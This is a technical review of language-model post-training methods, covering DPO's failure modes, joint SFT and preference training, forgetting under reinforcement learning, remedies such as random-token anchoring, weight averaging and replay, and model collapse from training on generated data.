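Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can make both the preferred and the rejected response less likely while its loss improves, because the loss depends only on the difference between their log-ratios. Demonstrations can correct this.

Suppose the reference model gives each of two responses a probability of 0.1, and training lowers the preferred one to 0.05 and the rejected one to 0.001. At β = 0.1, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.52, even though the preferred response is now half as likely. Most of the lost probability has gone to responses that nobody compared.

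A common remedy is to add an SFT loss on the preferred responses. In this example, that loss rises by 0.69, so the change increases the total loss if the SFT term's weight is above about 0.25.

*Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024) gives a theoretical reason for the extra term. It starts from a contest between the policy and an adversary that picks the reward model:

$$\max_\pi \min_r \; \eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big) + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{data}}(r)$$

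The last term measures how badly the reward model fits people's comparisons. The adversary chooses a reward model that lowers the policy's score relative to a baseline policy, π_base, but incurs a penalty for any misfit. The penalty is small for lowering the rewards of responses that the comparisons provide little information about, so the policy gains most from improvements the data supports.

The contest reduces to an ordinary training loss in three steps:

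1. Under suitable conditions, the maximum and minimum can change places. For a fixed reward r, the best policy then has the closed form from the KL penalty, and its penalised reward is β ln Z.
2. Rewriting the reward in terms of the policy, as in the derivation of DPO, makes the baseline's average reward β times its average of ln(π/π_ref), plus the same β ln Z, which cancels.
3. The same substitution turns the misfit term into the DPO loss.

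What remains, apart from a constant, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) - \eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\ln\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The second term is an SFT loss on the baseline's responses, weighted by ηβ. If the preferred responses come from the baseline, this term is the common remedy. It also anchors training to human data if people wrote those responses, though in practice models write most of them.

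The argument covers errors caused by too few comparisons, but not a bias that annotators share. If they consistently prefer longer answers, a reward model that ignores length fits their choices badly, so the adversary is unlikely to pick it.

### Training on demonstrations and preferences together

Developers usually run SFT and preference training as separate stages, and the second can undo some of the first. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) prove that for some pairs of datasets, DPO followed by SFT never reaches the best compromise between the two losses, however long each stage runs. Their proof covers a simplified model in which only the final layer learns, and it doesn't establish how common such datasets are. They also argue that DPO's built-in KL penalty can't prevent the forgetting, because the preference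 data and the SFT data cover different text.

Computing both losses at every step avoids the problem but takes more memory and time. Their method ALRIGHT uses less of both by picking one of the two losses at random for each update, with a fixed probability λ of choosing DPO. It resembles the schedule that Lewis and colleagues used for their negotiating agents, and it provably approaches the best compromise between the losses for the chosen λ. A variant called MAXRIGHT picks the loss with the larger weighted gap from its own best value, which requires estimating both best values beforehand.

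The researchers tested the methods on Llama 3 8B, using human preference data and SFT examples written by GPT-4. These results are for equal emphasis on the two losses. GPT-4 Turbo judged the win rates. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Method | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stages | 65.6% | 72.8% |
| Both losses at every step | 84.2% | 73.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 85.8% | 72.7% |
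| MAXRIGHT | 86.1% | 73.4% |

Joint training changed the win rate substantially but barely changed the MMLU score. Computing both losses at every step increased running time by up to 58%, while the two alternating methods increased it only slightly.

### ChatGLM's lost name and broken JSON

Zhipu AI used human-written examples for a narrower purpose in training its Chinese chatbot, ChatGLM. Hou, Niu and colleagues (2024) report in *ChatGLM-RLHF* that reinforcement learning damaged specific habits the model had learned in SFT. When asked who it was, it called itself "an AI assistant" instead of ChatGLM. It also produced invalid output in JSON, a structured format that other programs rely on.

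The developers suggest that the reward model couldn't judge such details, or that the SFT and reinforcement learning data were too different. They kept the KL penalty and added a next-token loss on a small set of human-annotated prompts and answers for particular tasks. InstructGPT's PPO-ptx had used broad web text for its added loss, but a few examples aimed at a known fault can address it more directly.

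Hou and colleagues list this loss among their main lessons and say that it reduces the shift in abilities. They give no comparison of training with and without it, so the size of the effect is unknown. The method also depends on noticing the fault first, because a buffer of JSON examples wouldn't protect a skill that nobody had thought to test.

### Costs of keeping the demonstrations

Keeping an SFT loss throughout reinforcement learning pulls the policy toward the demonstrators' skill level as well as their style. Suppose people answer a question correctly 70% of the time, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The policy that maximizes reward alone is always right. If the objective also includes γ times the average log probability of the human answers, the optimal policy is right 97% of the time at γ = 0.1 and 84% at γ = 1. Discarding wrong demonstrations removes this pull on tasks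 where a verifier can identify them, but on tasks such as essay writing there may be no reliable way to identify bad demonstrations.

An agent pulled toward human demonstrations can still surpass them. The Atari agent outscored the best demonstration it was given in 14 of 42 games, while an agent trained only to imitate never matched its demonstrator.

Demonstrations can also narrow exploration. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes a small test of CHORD on logic puzzles with a 0.6-billion-parameter model. Compared with an ordinary SFT baseline, CHORD raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 11.4% but lowered pass@8 from 40.0% to 31.3%. The test may exaggerate the drop in pass@8 because it started from a base model, which CHORD wasn't designed for.

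A small buffer also makes overfitting more likely. Khan and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with one fixed solution per problem. The loss on unseen solutions fell from 1.88 to 0.44 by step 1,000, then rose to 0.98 by step 5,000, although the training loss kept falling. Accuracy on new problems still rose from 56.5% to 62.4%, so a developer watching only accuracy would have missed the rising loss. The entropy of the model's answers fell from 2.45 to 0.85, compared with 1.35 after reinforcement learning. Holding back some demonstrations and tracking the loss on them would reveal the overfitting, but it would also shrink the buffer.

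Writing the demonstrations often takes the most work. A person can record thousands of Atari steps in a few minutes, but CHORD's 5,000 mathematics solutions contain about 31 million tokens, which would take people far longer to write by hand. Hou and colleagues add that expert answers become harder to collect as models improve, because the models can then learn only from better answers.

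## Penalties, replay and weight averaging compared on forgetting

Storing demonstrations or pretraining text is worthwhile only if training would otherwise damage the model's existing abilities. Recent measurements suggest that reinforcement learning often causes very little forgetting in text models, even without a KL penalty. Models that also process images can forget far more, and an average over benchmarks may not show the loss.

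### How much reinforcement learning forgets by itself

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared forgetting under SFT and reinforcement learning. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions or tool use, and a 7-billion-parameter robot controller on picking up a can. Both methods used the same prompts. The reinforcement learning runs used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) with no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Gentler settings can reduce both learning and forgetting, so they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between the two.

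Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the new task while leaving scores on older benchmarks almost unchanged. SFT reached similar accuracy only when it also lost old abilities, most of all in mathematics.

The best predictor of forgetting that Shenfeld and colleagues found for either method was the forward KL from the starting model to the trained one, measured on the new task's prompts. In the language models, a quadratic curve in this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image classifier, it explained 96%, compared with 93% for the reverse KL and at most 58% for any measure of how far the weights had moved. A developer can compute this divergence during training without any data from old tasks. But it is a correlation across runs, and they say they can't yet explain why a larger shift on one task should damage others.

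The image classifier had to say whether a handwritten digit was even or odd, and any digit with the right parity counted as correct. Many different policies therefore score 100%. Suppose that for a certain even digit the starting model answers "4" with probability 0.5, "0" with probability 0.1, and some odd digit the rest of the time. These three policies are all always right:

| Policy | KL from the starting model (nats) |
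|---|---|
| "4" and "0" in their old proportions, 5 to 1 | 0.51 |
| Always "4" | 0.69 |
| Always "0" | 2.30 |

SFT moves the model toward whichever policy its labels represent. When Shenfeld and colleagues chose the labels that minimised divergence from the original model, SFT forgot even less than reinforcement learning did. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off between new-task performance and forgetting. The amount of forgetting evidently depends on the policy that training produces, and SFT can forget little if its data is close enough to what the model already does.

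### Fresh samples matter more than the penalty

Reinforcement learning tends to find a solution close to the starting model because it learns from answers the policy already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove, for an idealised set of policies and a pass-or-fail reward, that it converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. This policy is the starting model restricted to its correct answers, which is also the distribution that repeated reference resets approach. The theory matches the experiments only loosely, because real networks don't meet the theorem's conditions and the theorem concerns the reverse KL, whereas the forward KL predicted forgetting better in the experiments.

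A comparison of four methods on the chemistry questions tested which part of reinforcement learning protected against forgetting. GRPO and a simpler method that trains only on the correct samples both used answers sampled from the current policy, while SFT and a preference method called SimPO used stored answers. SimPO forgot about as much as SFT even though it also learns from wrong answers, and the simpler sampling method did about as well as GRPO. The protection therefore came from on-policy data, not from penalising mistakes.

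Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*, using four Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. They also tested the KL penalty by running GRPO with it (β = 0.05) and without it (β = 0). Both settings produced similar gains on the target task and similar average losses on other tasks, except when they trained Llama models to follow instructions. On this evidence, the developers who dropped the penalty from reasoning training gave up little protection against forgetting.

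Their "Self-SFT" runs sampled answers from the starting model, kept the correct ones, and trained the model on them. This caused more forgetting than reinforcement learning for a similar gain, which is surprising given the theorem. The kept samples come from exactly the nearest always-correct distribution, so training on them should have done little harm. The extra forgetting is probably because the model learned the particular wording of a fixed set of samples as well as the distribution behind them. Lowering the learning rate tenfold reduced the forgetting, but then the model didn't reach the same accuracy, even with five times as many passes over the data.

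Generating new samples at the start of each pass substantially reduced forgetting. This is encouraging for self-training in rounds, since each round uses fairly recent samples. A loop that kept training on answers from its first round would lose much of this benefit.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning with bell curves. The target distribution has an "old" hump for existing knowledge and a "new" one for the task. They compared minimising the forward KL, which corresponds to SFT, with minimising the reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning. They stopped training when the policy's overlap with the new hump had risen by 0.9.

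| Shape of the policy | Loss of overlap with the old hump, forward KL | Same, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One hump | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Two humps | 0.12 | Almost none |

When the distribution has two modes, training with the reverse KL can move one and leave the other in place. The forward KL here averages over samples from the new task, so nothing in it protects the old mode. A forward KL used as an anchor can still protect against forgetting, because it averages over old behaviour.

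### What an average can hide

Chen and colleagues averaged forgetting over tasks, so small gains on some tasks could have hidden a large loss on another. In *CFA*, Kumar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such losses in Qwen3-VL, a family of models that process images and text. They trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters on one task at a time: planning a route through a grid, answering multiple-choice questions about medical images, or solving visual puzzles. After 600 steps, they tested each model on ten other benchmarks.

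They summarise the results with a *worst-k curve*, the average change over the k benchmarks that suffered most. Suppose a model's scores change by −40% on counting objects, +2% on reading documents, +15% on geometry and +25% on general reasoning:

| k | Average change over the worst k |
|---|---|
| 1 | −40% |
| 2 | −19% |
| 3 | −7.7% |
| 4 | +0.5% |

The last row is the usual average, which shows no sign of a problem. Kumar and colleagues got a very similar result when they trained the 2-billion-parameter model on routes using GRPO with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly toward zero. The average rose by 0.4%, but the score for counting objects fell by 40.5%. Of the 68 runs that learned their task well enough to be included, 20 had an average loss below 5% but lost more than 20% on at least one benchmark.

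The largest loss under plain GRPO, 67.4%, came from a different kind of run, on medical questions. The paper's abstract pairs this figure with flat averages, but all ten benchmarks fell in that run, by about 36% on average, so anyone who checked the average would have noticed. Reading a sample of the output might not have been enough, because the model still wrote fluent, well-structured reasoning, though it no longer matched the pictures and sometimes described objects that weren't there.

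A worst-k curve also exaggerates small losses, because it selects the largest measured drop, which is partly due to chance. At the smallest model size, each score has a random error of around 5% of its value. With ten independent errors of this size, the worst benchmark would appear to fall by about 8% on average even if the model had forgotten nothing. Random error is far too small to explain losses of 30% or 60%, but differences between single-digit losses mean little.

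### A penalty measured on random tokens

The remedy that Kumar and colleagues propose, content-free anchoring (CFA), still penalises divergence from the frozen starting model, but on meaningless text. It works like this:

1. Before training, the program draws 1,280 sequences of 2,048 tokens, choosing every token uniformly at random from the ordinary vocabulary.
2. The starting model reads each sequence once and gives probabilities for the next token at every position. The program uses them to average the tokens' embeddings, the vectors with which the model represents tokens, and stores the result. It can then remove the starting model from GPU memory.
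3. At each training step, the policy reads a few of these sequences, and the program computes the same averages from the policy's probabilities.
4. The program adds the squared distance between the two sets of averages to the reinforcement learning loss.

For B sequences of length T, the added loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{anchor}} = \frac{\lambda}{BT}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{it}\,\big\lVert \mu_{it}(\pi)-\mu_{it}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big\rVert^2$$

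where μ is the average embedding and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the policy moves some probability from "big" to "large". The average embedding barely changes if the two tokens have similar embeddings, so the penalty is small. If the same probability moves from "big" to "Tuesday", the penalty is much larger. The KL divergence would treat both shifts alike if the starting model had given "large" and "Tuesday" the same probability.

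The weight w depends on how much the log probability of the next token varies under the starting model. It is zero when one token is certain or when all tokens are equally likely. Kumar and colleagues intend it to emphasise points where the model is choosing between a few plausible continuations. But an exact 50–50 choice between two tokens also gets a weight of zero.

Anchoring on random tokens can protect real abilities because all inputs share many of the same weights, so an update that damages chart reading will probably also change what the model predicts after random tokens. The paper makes this precise with a *transfer coefficient*. Each direction of change in the weights has a ratio of its effect on the old ability to its effect on the anchor loss, and the coefficient is the largest ratio among the directions in which training moves. For small updates, drift in the ability can't exceed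 the coefficient times the anchor loss, so with a coefficient of 3 and an anchor loss of 0.01, it is at most about 0.03. If one of these directions damages the ability without affecting the anchors, the coefficient is infinite and there is no protection.

Kumar and colleagues calculated these coefficients exactly in a tiny network with ten artificial abilities. They compared random inputs with real inputs covering six of the ten. For the four uncovered abilities, the coefficients were 2.0 to 3.3 with random inputs and 7.4 to 19.3 with real ones. The lower coefficients favour random inputs when developers don't know which abilities are at risk. In a second setting, where each ability used only a narrow range of inputs and some overlapped strongly with the new task, real inputs protected the covered abilities better than random ones did.

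### Worst losses under each penalty

The next table gives the largest loss on any of the ten benchmarks, as a percentage of the starting score. GSPO resembles GRPO but clips updates by whole response instead of by token. CFA adds its penalty to GSPO. The "real anchors" column uses the same penalty on images and questions from public training sets. In the two bracketed runs, GRPO learned too little of its task for a fair comparison.

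| Task and model size | GRPO | GRPO with KL penalty | GSPO | GSPO with real anchors | GSPO with random anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routes, 2B | (15.2) | 33.2 | 27.9 | 14.1 | 3.5 |
| Routes, 4B | 27.3 | 6.3 | 3.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Routes, 8B | 18.6 | 14.2 | 22.6 | 12.1 | 3.1 |
| Medical, 2B | 67.4 | 36.0 | 49.9 | 8.2 | 0.3 |
| Medical, 4B | 14.5 | 16.8 | 36.0 | 13.6 | 3.6 |
| Medical, 8B | 21.8 | 7.6 | 53.2 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
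| Puzzles, 2B | 26.9 | 28.4 | 39.8 | 20.2 | 9.1 |
| Puzzles, 4B | (50.2) | 7.8 | 38.9 | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Puzzles, 8B | 28.2 | 9.6 | 38.9 | 7.1 | 4.4 |

The ordinary KL penalty helped, but not reliably: it reduced the worst loss in five of the seven fair comparisons. Random anchors kept the loss between 0.1% and 9.1% in every case. Every baseline that Kumar and colleagues ran lost at least 36% in its worst result, though that result was picked from up to nine combinations of task and model size. The KL penalty lost 36% on medical questions at 2 billion parameters, slightly more than its next-worst loss, and between 8% and 14% at 8 billion.

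Directly restricting changes to the weights worked less well. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates before training which weights matter for old abilities and penalises changes to them. It did very well on medical questions with the smallest model, but the 4-billion-parameter model's score for reading documents fell from 64.4 to 3.8 with EWC. Kumar and colleagues found that within about 120 steps, training moves the weights out of the region where an estimate made at the start is accurate.

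The anchor also works with SFT. On medical questions, SFT alone had a worst loss of 78.8%. Adding random anchors reduced this to 9.1%, while task accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 92.5%. Loops that fine-tune on selected samples could therefore use the anchor too.

### Where the penalty is measured

The ordinary KL penalty sees only the policy's responses to prompts from the training task, which is probably why raising β didn't restore InstructGPT's lost abilities as pretraining text did. CFA's ablations help separate the location of the penalty from its form, because they include KL penalties measured on the anchors. These are the results for routes with the 2-billion-parameter model:

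| Penalty | Measured on | Worst loss | Accuracy on routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GSPO) | | 27.9% | 78.7% |
| KL (with GRPO) | Responses to the task | 33.2% | 75.7% |
| KL | Real images and questions | 15.3% | 82.9% |
| KL | Random tokens | 14.5% | 84.2% |
| KL, weighted by position | Random tokens | 5.8% | 91.9% |
| Embedding distance, weighted by position | Real images and questions | 14.1% | 85.7% |
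| Embedding distance, weighted by position | Random tokens | 3.5% | 87.0% |

Computing the KL penalty on text from outside the training task roughly halved the worst loss. With the same weighting by position, a KL penalty on random tokens nearly matched the embedding distance and left the model better at the training task. Most of these results come from single runs, so the gap between 5.8% and 3.5% could be chance. The choice of text and the weighting seem to matter more than replacing KL with embedding distance.

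The number of anchors also matters. With 320 sequences, the worst loss was 14.6% for random anchors and 9.3% for real ones. With 640, it was 8.6% for random anchors and 25.5% for real ones. Comparing equal numbers of sequences favours random anchors, because a real anchor contains only about 490 tokens that count toward the penalty. At about 0.65 million tokens each, the two tied on the worst benchmark. At about 1.3 million, random anchors had the smaller loss, 8.6% against 13.3%.

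### Abilities close to the new task

Random anchors can prevent damage that is incidental to learning a new task, but they can't resolve a real conflict between the task and an old ability. If learning the task requires weight changes that spoil the old ability, developers must either give up some of the new skill or use data about the old one to find a different solution. Kumar and colleagues created such a conflict by training a text model on arithmetic with the operators' meanings swapped, and its score on ordinary school problems fell from 25.5 to 13.8. They don't expect random anchors to prevent this drop, since the model has to behave differently on almost the same input.

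Their anchors also contain only text, so they never pass through the part of the network that processes images. By their own theory, the penalty therefore doesn't measure changes to that part, though developers can prevent such changes by freezing it.

The case for any anchor is weaker in text-only training, where there is less forgetting to prevent. Excluding the artificial conflicts, the worst loss on any benchmark across four text models was 7.2%, which is consistent with the low forgetting in *RL's Razor* and *Retaining by Doing*. Random anchors reduced that loss to 1.7% with almost no change in task accuracy.

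How much the model already knows may also matter. Shenfeld and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues both trained a three-layer network to learn the parity of digits while remembering items of clothing. Shenfeld and colleagues' network had already seen some of the parity task during pretraining, and reinforcement learning preserved much of its older ability. Kumar and colleagues' network had seen only clothing, and its accuracy on clothing fell from 88.7% to 16.7%. Reinforcement learning can stay close to the starting model when that model already gives some right answers for good reasons, but learning a task from scratch probably requires larger changes. Kumar and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the larger models, though the correlation they report between prior skill and retention is only 0.4 across nine cases, which could easily be chance.

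### Averaging the old and new weights

A simpler remedy leaves training alone and combines the models before and after it. If θ₀ stands for the old weights and θ for the new ones, the combined model has weights

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

With α = 0.6, a weight that training moved from 0.20 to 0.30 becomes 0.26. A developer can try many values of α without retraining.

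Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, found weight averaging surprisingly effective. They mainly used OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with public pretraining data, and trained it in a self-training loop, repeatedly fine-tuning it on whichever of its own responses a reward model scored highest. As the reward rose, translation and reading comprehension steadily got worse, while common-sense reasoning improved at first and then declined.

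The paper compared averaging with stopping early, penalising changes to the weights, training only small added matrices (LoRA), and distillation, which penalises differences from the old model's outputs. Every method reduced forgetting but lowered the reward. Averaging gave the best trade-off in nearly all cases, and a comparison with a KL penalty in PPO led to a similar conclusion. The paper suggests that the old and new models rely on partly different features, especially in the lower layers, and that the averaged model can use both. A refined version chooses a separate mixing ratio α for each group of layers.

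They also replayed pretraining text, using up to four times as much of it as reinforcement learning data. Replay still did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. The replayed text was only about 0.01% of the pretraining data, which they think was too little to cover everything the model could forget. The result doesn't settle which method is better, because InstructGPT's developers had needed more replay, at eight passages per response.

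Averaging did less well in the newer tests. Kumar and colleagues applied it to the 2-billion-parameter model trained on routes:

| Model | Accuracy on routes | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| GSPO | 78.7% | 27.9% |
| Average, α = 0.4 | 19.9% | 12.3% |
| Average, α = 0.6 | 71.5% | 10.1% |
| GSPO with random anchors | 87.0% | 3.5% |

The new skill appears abruptly somewhere between α = 0.4 and 0.6. The starting model solved only 3.5% of the route problems, so averaging had hardly any existing skill to build on. Lin and colleagues were adjusting the style and helpfulness of a model that could already answer questions, which probably suits averaging better.

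Over many rounds, the effect of averaging also depends on which old model is used. Suppose each round would move the weights by the same amount, Δ. Averaging with the original model after every round at α = 0.6 limits the total movement to 0.6Δ/(1 − 0.6), or 1.5Δ. Averaging with the *previous* round's model moves the weights by 0.6Δ each time, so total drift has no limit, as with a resetting reference model.

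### Which comparisons are fair

Chen and colleagues' test of β is the cleanest evidence on the KL penalty because it changes only the penalty, though its use of average losses is a weakness. Their comparison of reinforcement learning with ordinary SFT is less clean because the SFT answers came from a different, 70-billion-parameter model. The Self-SFT runs partly make up for this.

In CFA, the fairest comparison is between GSPO with and without anchors. Repeating the route experiment with three random seeds gave average worst losses of 27.1% without anchors, 13.7% with real ones and 3.8% with random ones. The comparison with the KL penalty is less fair because it involves a different base algorithm. The researchers also chose settings by accuracy on the new task, which tends to favour a weak penalty, and tried β only from 0.001 to 0.01, whereas Chen and colleagues used 0.05.

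Single runs of the KL baseline can also be misleading. When Kumar and colleagues trained Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, on medical questions, the worst loss was 13.4% with plain GRPO and 52.7% with a KL penalty at β = 0.001. A penalty this weak is unlikely to have caused that much damage, so chance or the untuned learning rate may explain much of the difference.

The measured training times have the same mismatch:

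| Method | Seconds per step | Increase over its base algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 123.5 | |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 169.5 | 37% |
| GSPO | 140.0 | |
| GSPO with random anchors | 156.0 | 11% |

By the paper's count, CFA adds three times as many arithmetic operations per step as the KL penalty. It is still faster in practice, partly because the policy processes the anchors in parallel and the starting model no longer occupies GPU memory. A more efficient implementation of the KL penalty might narrow the speed gap.

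Of the three methods, replay has the least evidence. Kumar and colleagues tested it only in the three-layer network, where it kept accuracy on clothing at 86.6%, compared with 86.4% for random anchors. Their real anchors don't test replay, because they supply only the inputs, and the policy learns to match the old model's predictions instead of human answers. Lin and colleagues tested replay, a KL penalty and averaging, but only on one 3-billion-parameter model and without a verifiable reward.

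## Whether the anchoring data must be written by people

Kumar and colleagues preserved a model's old abilities using random tokens, so an anchor can work without human text. But models trained repeatedly on generated text lose variety and accuracy, and including a modest share of human-written data often prevents this. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because preserving what a model can already do is easier than keeping its output close to what people write.

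### Replaying text the model wrote itself

A language model learns to imitate its pretraining text, so its samples approximate that text. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested whether such samples could replace the original text in replay. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general web text, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens of mathematical text. During fine-tuning they added a replay loss with a weight of 10, computed either on real pretraining text or on text generated by a frozen copy of the pretrained model.

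They also tried two losses: the ordinary next-token loss and the forward KL from the frozen model's next-token probabilities to the new model's. The KL loss led to the least forgetting with both real and generated text, but the next-token loss was only slightly worse. Models trained with LoRA, which updates only small added matrices, learned less mathematics and forgot more.

Replaying an old model's text with the next-token loss also amounts to a forward KL penalty toward that model, for the same reason that InstructGPT's pretraining term is a forward KL from web text. The explicit KL loss is less noisy because it uses the old model's probabilities for every possible next token, while the next-token loss uses only the sampled token.

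Chat models are harder to sample from, since they normally write replies rather than whole documents. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, they prompted it with only the marker that opens a document. It produced text much like pretraining data, including the start of a medical paper, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three tests of science and general knowledge, and public web text worked equally well.

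With the next-token loss, however, the public text caused more forgetting than no replay. Marek and colleagues suggest that the model had to learn a new distribution, whereas the KL penalty only trained it to keep its old predictions. Kotha and Liang succeeded with similar substitutes and a next-token loss, but in their Llama experiments they measured performance on the new task.

Replay can't create spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model that had already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter couldn't improve at Spanish without getting worse at English, even with a KL penalty on its own text, whereas a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could. Most of the paper's experiments use models with at most 46 million parameters, and all use supervised training on new data, so the evidence doesn't directly apply to reinforcement learning on large models. Some developers use both kinds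 of text. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes mixing original post-training data with replay generated by the base model, Nemotron 3 Super.

### Replaying a policy's earlier successes

Reinforcement learning produces its own replay material, since every correct answer the policy gives can later serve as a demonstration. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) found in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that policies stop solving some problems they once solved, even when the set of training problems never changes.

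Under group relative policy optimisation, a problem stops contributing to the update once the policy has mastered it, and updates for other problems can then make the policy forget the solution. If it forgets so thoroughly that every sample fails, the problem still contributes nothing. Shen and colleagues call this forgetting endogenous because the training process causes it, rather than a change of task.

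They used supervised training to isolate the effect of order. They saved every response that had received a positive advantage during a reinforcement learning run, then fine-tuned two copies of the starting model on those responses, with identical settings and one pass through the data. One copy saw the responses in their original order and the other in a shuffled order.

Two metrics separate learning from forgetting. *Attained gain* is the best success rate the model has reached on a problem minus its initial success rate, averaged over problems. *Unrecovered loss* is the best success rate minus the current one. If a model's success on a problem goes from 20% to 70% and then falls to 50%, the attained gain is 50 points and the unrecovered loss is 20. The difference, 30 points, is the net improvement.

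| Task and model | Order | Attained gain | Unrecovered loss | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 15.6 | 7.9 | 23.2 | 51.9 |
| | Shuffled | 14.0 | 3.6 | 26.0 | 59.4 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 41.8 | 12.4 | 53.2 | 71.2 |
| | Shuffled | 37.5 | 4.3 | 57.0 | 77.6 |
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | Original | 54.0 | 9.5 | 51.0 | 79.6 |
| | Shuffled | 48.6 | 7.2 | 47.9 | 79.2 |

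In all six settings tested, the original order led to more learning and more forgetting than shuffling. Shuffling gave a better pass@1 in four settings and a better pass@64 in five.

A live training run can replay the policy's old responses, though it can't shuffle in ones the policy hasn't written yet. Shen and colleagues stored the policy's correct responses and added a next-token loss on them with a weight of 0.1. Their program chooses a problem for replay more often when the policy's recent success rate on it is low, and less often just after using it. Each pair of numbers in the next table gives the result for ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, then for the same method with replay.

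| Task and model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 before training | Pass@64 after | Unrecovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, Qwen2.5-3B | 93.4 / 96.6 | 76.4 | 98.0 / 100.0 | 5.7 / 2.4 |
| Letter arithmetic, Qwen2.5-3B | 31.8 / 58.6 | 22.4 | 31.8 / 59.4 | 0.2 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.2 3B | 19.7 / 19.9 | 60.2 | 42.7 / 57.8 | 7.7 / 1.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 34.4 / 41.3 | 77.3 | 68.8 / 75.5 | 17.5 / 4.5 |
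| Programming, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.0 / 65.2 | 84.8 | 70.3 / 83.7 | 7.9 / 4.1 |
| Programming, Llama 3.2 3B | 60.5 / 59.6 | 80.8 | 69.8 / 77.9 | 9.1 / 6.6 |

Replay prevented most of the diversity loss in mathematics and programming, though pass@64 still ended 1 to 3 points below the starting model's in all six settings. Forgetting did the most damage on the letter-arithmetic puzzles, in which each letter stands for a digit. Without replay, the policy stopped improving on them within about 150 steps. It had forgotten some problems so completely that it no longer sampled a correct answer, and the share of training problems with any learning signal fell to zero. Unrecovered loss was low in that run only because the policy had learned so little.

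Replay also did better than a KL penalty toward the starting model. On mathematics, a penalty with β of 0.001 or 0.01 reduced learning and still left more unrecovered loss than replay did. On programming, where the starting model could already solve most problems within 64 tries, the stronger penalty preserved that range but sharply limited the gain. This makes sense, since the starting model can't anchor a skill that the policy acquired later. At learning rates of 3 × 10⁻⁶ and above, ordinary training collapsed and the KL penalty didn't reliably prevent the collapse, while training with replay stayed stable.

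Another remedy subtracts the average of a problem's last 64 or 128 rewards instead of the current group's average, so a group of failures still produces an update. On programming problems, this improved pass@1 over ordinary training, but it led to more forgetting and a lower pass@64 than replay did. The update makes the current failures less likely but does not train the policy on the old success.

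Unrecovered loss is partly due to noise, because the best of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. After correcting for this on the training problems, Shen and colleagues still found substantial forgetting in mathematics but little in programming. The experiments also score only correctness, so replaying a policy's successes could reinforce language drift.

### Refitting a Gaussian to its own samples

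The case for human data rests mainly on model collapse, which already appears in a one-dimensional Gaussian, or bell curve. Draw n samples from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², fit a new Gaussian to them by maximum likelihood, draw n samples from the new one, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, x̄. The samples lie slightly closer to x̄ than to μ, so the fitted variance is slightly too small on average:

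$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac1n\sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2\right] = \sigma^2 - \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar x-\mu)^2\big] = \sigma^2 - \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \left(1-\frac1n\right)\sigma^2$$

With n = 100, each round removes 1% of the expected variance, leaving 37% after 100 rounds. A typical run has about 13% left, which is below the average because a few runs with unusually high variance raise it.

Dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the bias in the variance estimate but doesn't prevent collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit. The expected variance stays constant only because a shrinking fraction of runs have increasingly large variances. The mean also drifts, because each round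 adds a random step that later rounds don't correct.

Now suppose that each training sample has a probability h of coming from the human distribution, whose variance is 1. If the mean never moved, the variance v would settle where the human samples exactly replaced what refitting removes:

$$v = \left(1-\frac1n\right)\big(h+(1-h)v\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad v = \frac{(1-1/n)\,h}{1-(1-1/n)(1-h)}$$

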